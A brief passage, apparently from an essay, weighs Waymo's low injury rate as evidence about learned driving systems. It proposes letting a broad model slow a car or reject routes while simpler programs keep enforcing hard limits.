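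Waymo's low injury rate is better evidence that a system with learned components can cope with surprises, because 271 million miles of driving on real streets must have included many that nobody had listed in advance. But the rate doesn't measure how much broad learning contributed, since the cars also rely on detailed maps, hand-written rules and remote staff.

A broad model can be useful without having full control. Engineers could let it slow the car or reject a route, but never override a limit that a simpler program enforces. Its mistakes would then mostly cause needless braking, as long as nobody had relaxed the other safeguards because of the model.
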